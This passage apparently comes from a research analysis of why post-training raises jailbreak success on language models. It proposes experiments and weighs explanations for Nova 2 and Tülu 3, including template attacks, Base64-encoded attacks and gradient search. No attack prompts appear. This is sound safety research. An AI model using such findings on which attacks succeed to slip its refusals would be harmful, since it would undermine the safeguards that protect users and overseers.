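| Damage to refusal features | Penalise changes to those features on harmful prompts | ASR rises less at the same maths score |
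| New abilities | Train only on decoding harmless text | ASR rises on encoded attacks but not on others |
| Fitting known attacks | Use more varied jailbreaks in the safety data | ASR rises less on attacks left out of training |

Every branch should be tested on the same fixed attacks, new attacks made for that branch, plain harmful requests, harmless requests that look suspicious, and harmless requests in jailbreak disguises. The last two tests take few resources and are the most likely to distinguish the effects of boundary data from those of new abilities.

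Branches also need to be compared at equal capability rather than after equal numbers of steps, because a penalty that protects refusal features might slow learning. Replacing maths problems with safety examples could slow it too, so it is better to add the safety examples and train slightly longer.

Two causes can also produce the same loss of robustness. Suppose ASR rises by 10 points in the original recipe, by 4 without boundary data and by 3 with extra safety examples. The two changes seem to prevent 6 and 7 points of the rise, which add up to more than 10. Training a branch with both changes would show how much their effects overlap. If ASR rises by 2 points in that branch, most of the benefit is shared.

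The basic design has six branches with three seeds each, so it needs 18 training runs, plus short runs to measure the effect of the safety examples at the starting checkpoint. This is feasible for post-training an 8-billion-parameter model. Chang and colleagues found that different pretraining runs leave models vulnerable to different jailbreaks, so the most striking results should be repeated on a second base model.

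### Which causes fit Nova 2 and Tülu 3?

For Nova 2, boundary data is the best guess, mainly because Dupuy and colleagues, who knew what went into the training, name it as a reason. But their other reason, balancing refusals with following instructions, fits the reward-based explanation just as well, and they didn't report refusals of harmless requests, which might decide between the two. The preference for boundary data is therefore weak, and the rise and fall itself may not be real.

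Rewards that ignore safety are the explanation that best fits Tülu 3, since attack success rose during DPO and again during RLVR, which gave no reward for refusing. However, RLVR had a clear effect only on template attacks, and a general habit of answering everything should have made the other attacks more successful too. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't test harmless requests, so a shift in the refusal boundary could explain the rise during DPO nearly as well.

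A new ability to handle Base64 could explain part of the template result, since two of the eight templates use it. If tries are independent, template success per try rose by about 10 percentage points during RLVR. Success with the two Base64 templates would have had to rise by about 40 points to account for all of that. Such a rise seems unlikely in a stage that trained the model on maths and precise instructions, but separate results for each template would show whether it happened.

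Overfitting is the weakest explanation for the Tülu 3 results. Chang and colleagues note that the model's safety data includes jailbreaks collected from real users, and some of the attack templates are well-known jailbreaks of that kind. Overfitting should have kept the model resistant to familiar attacks while making it more vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. Instead, RLVR hardly changed its resistance to gradient search, the least familiar of the three attacks, and made it much more vulnerable to templates.
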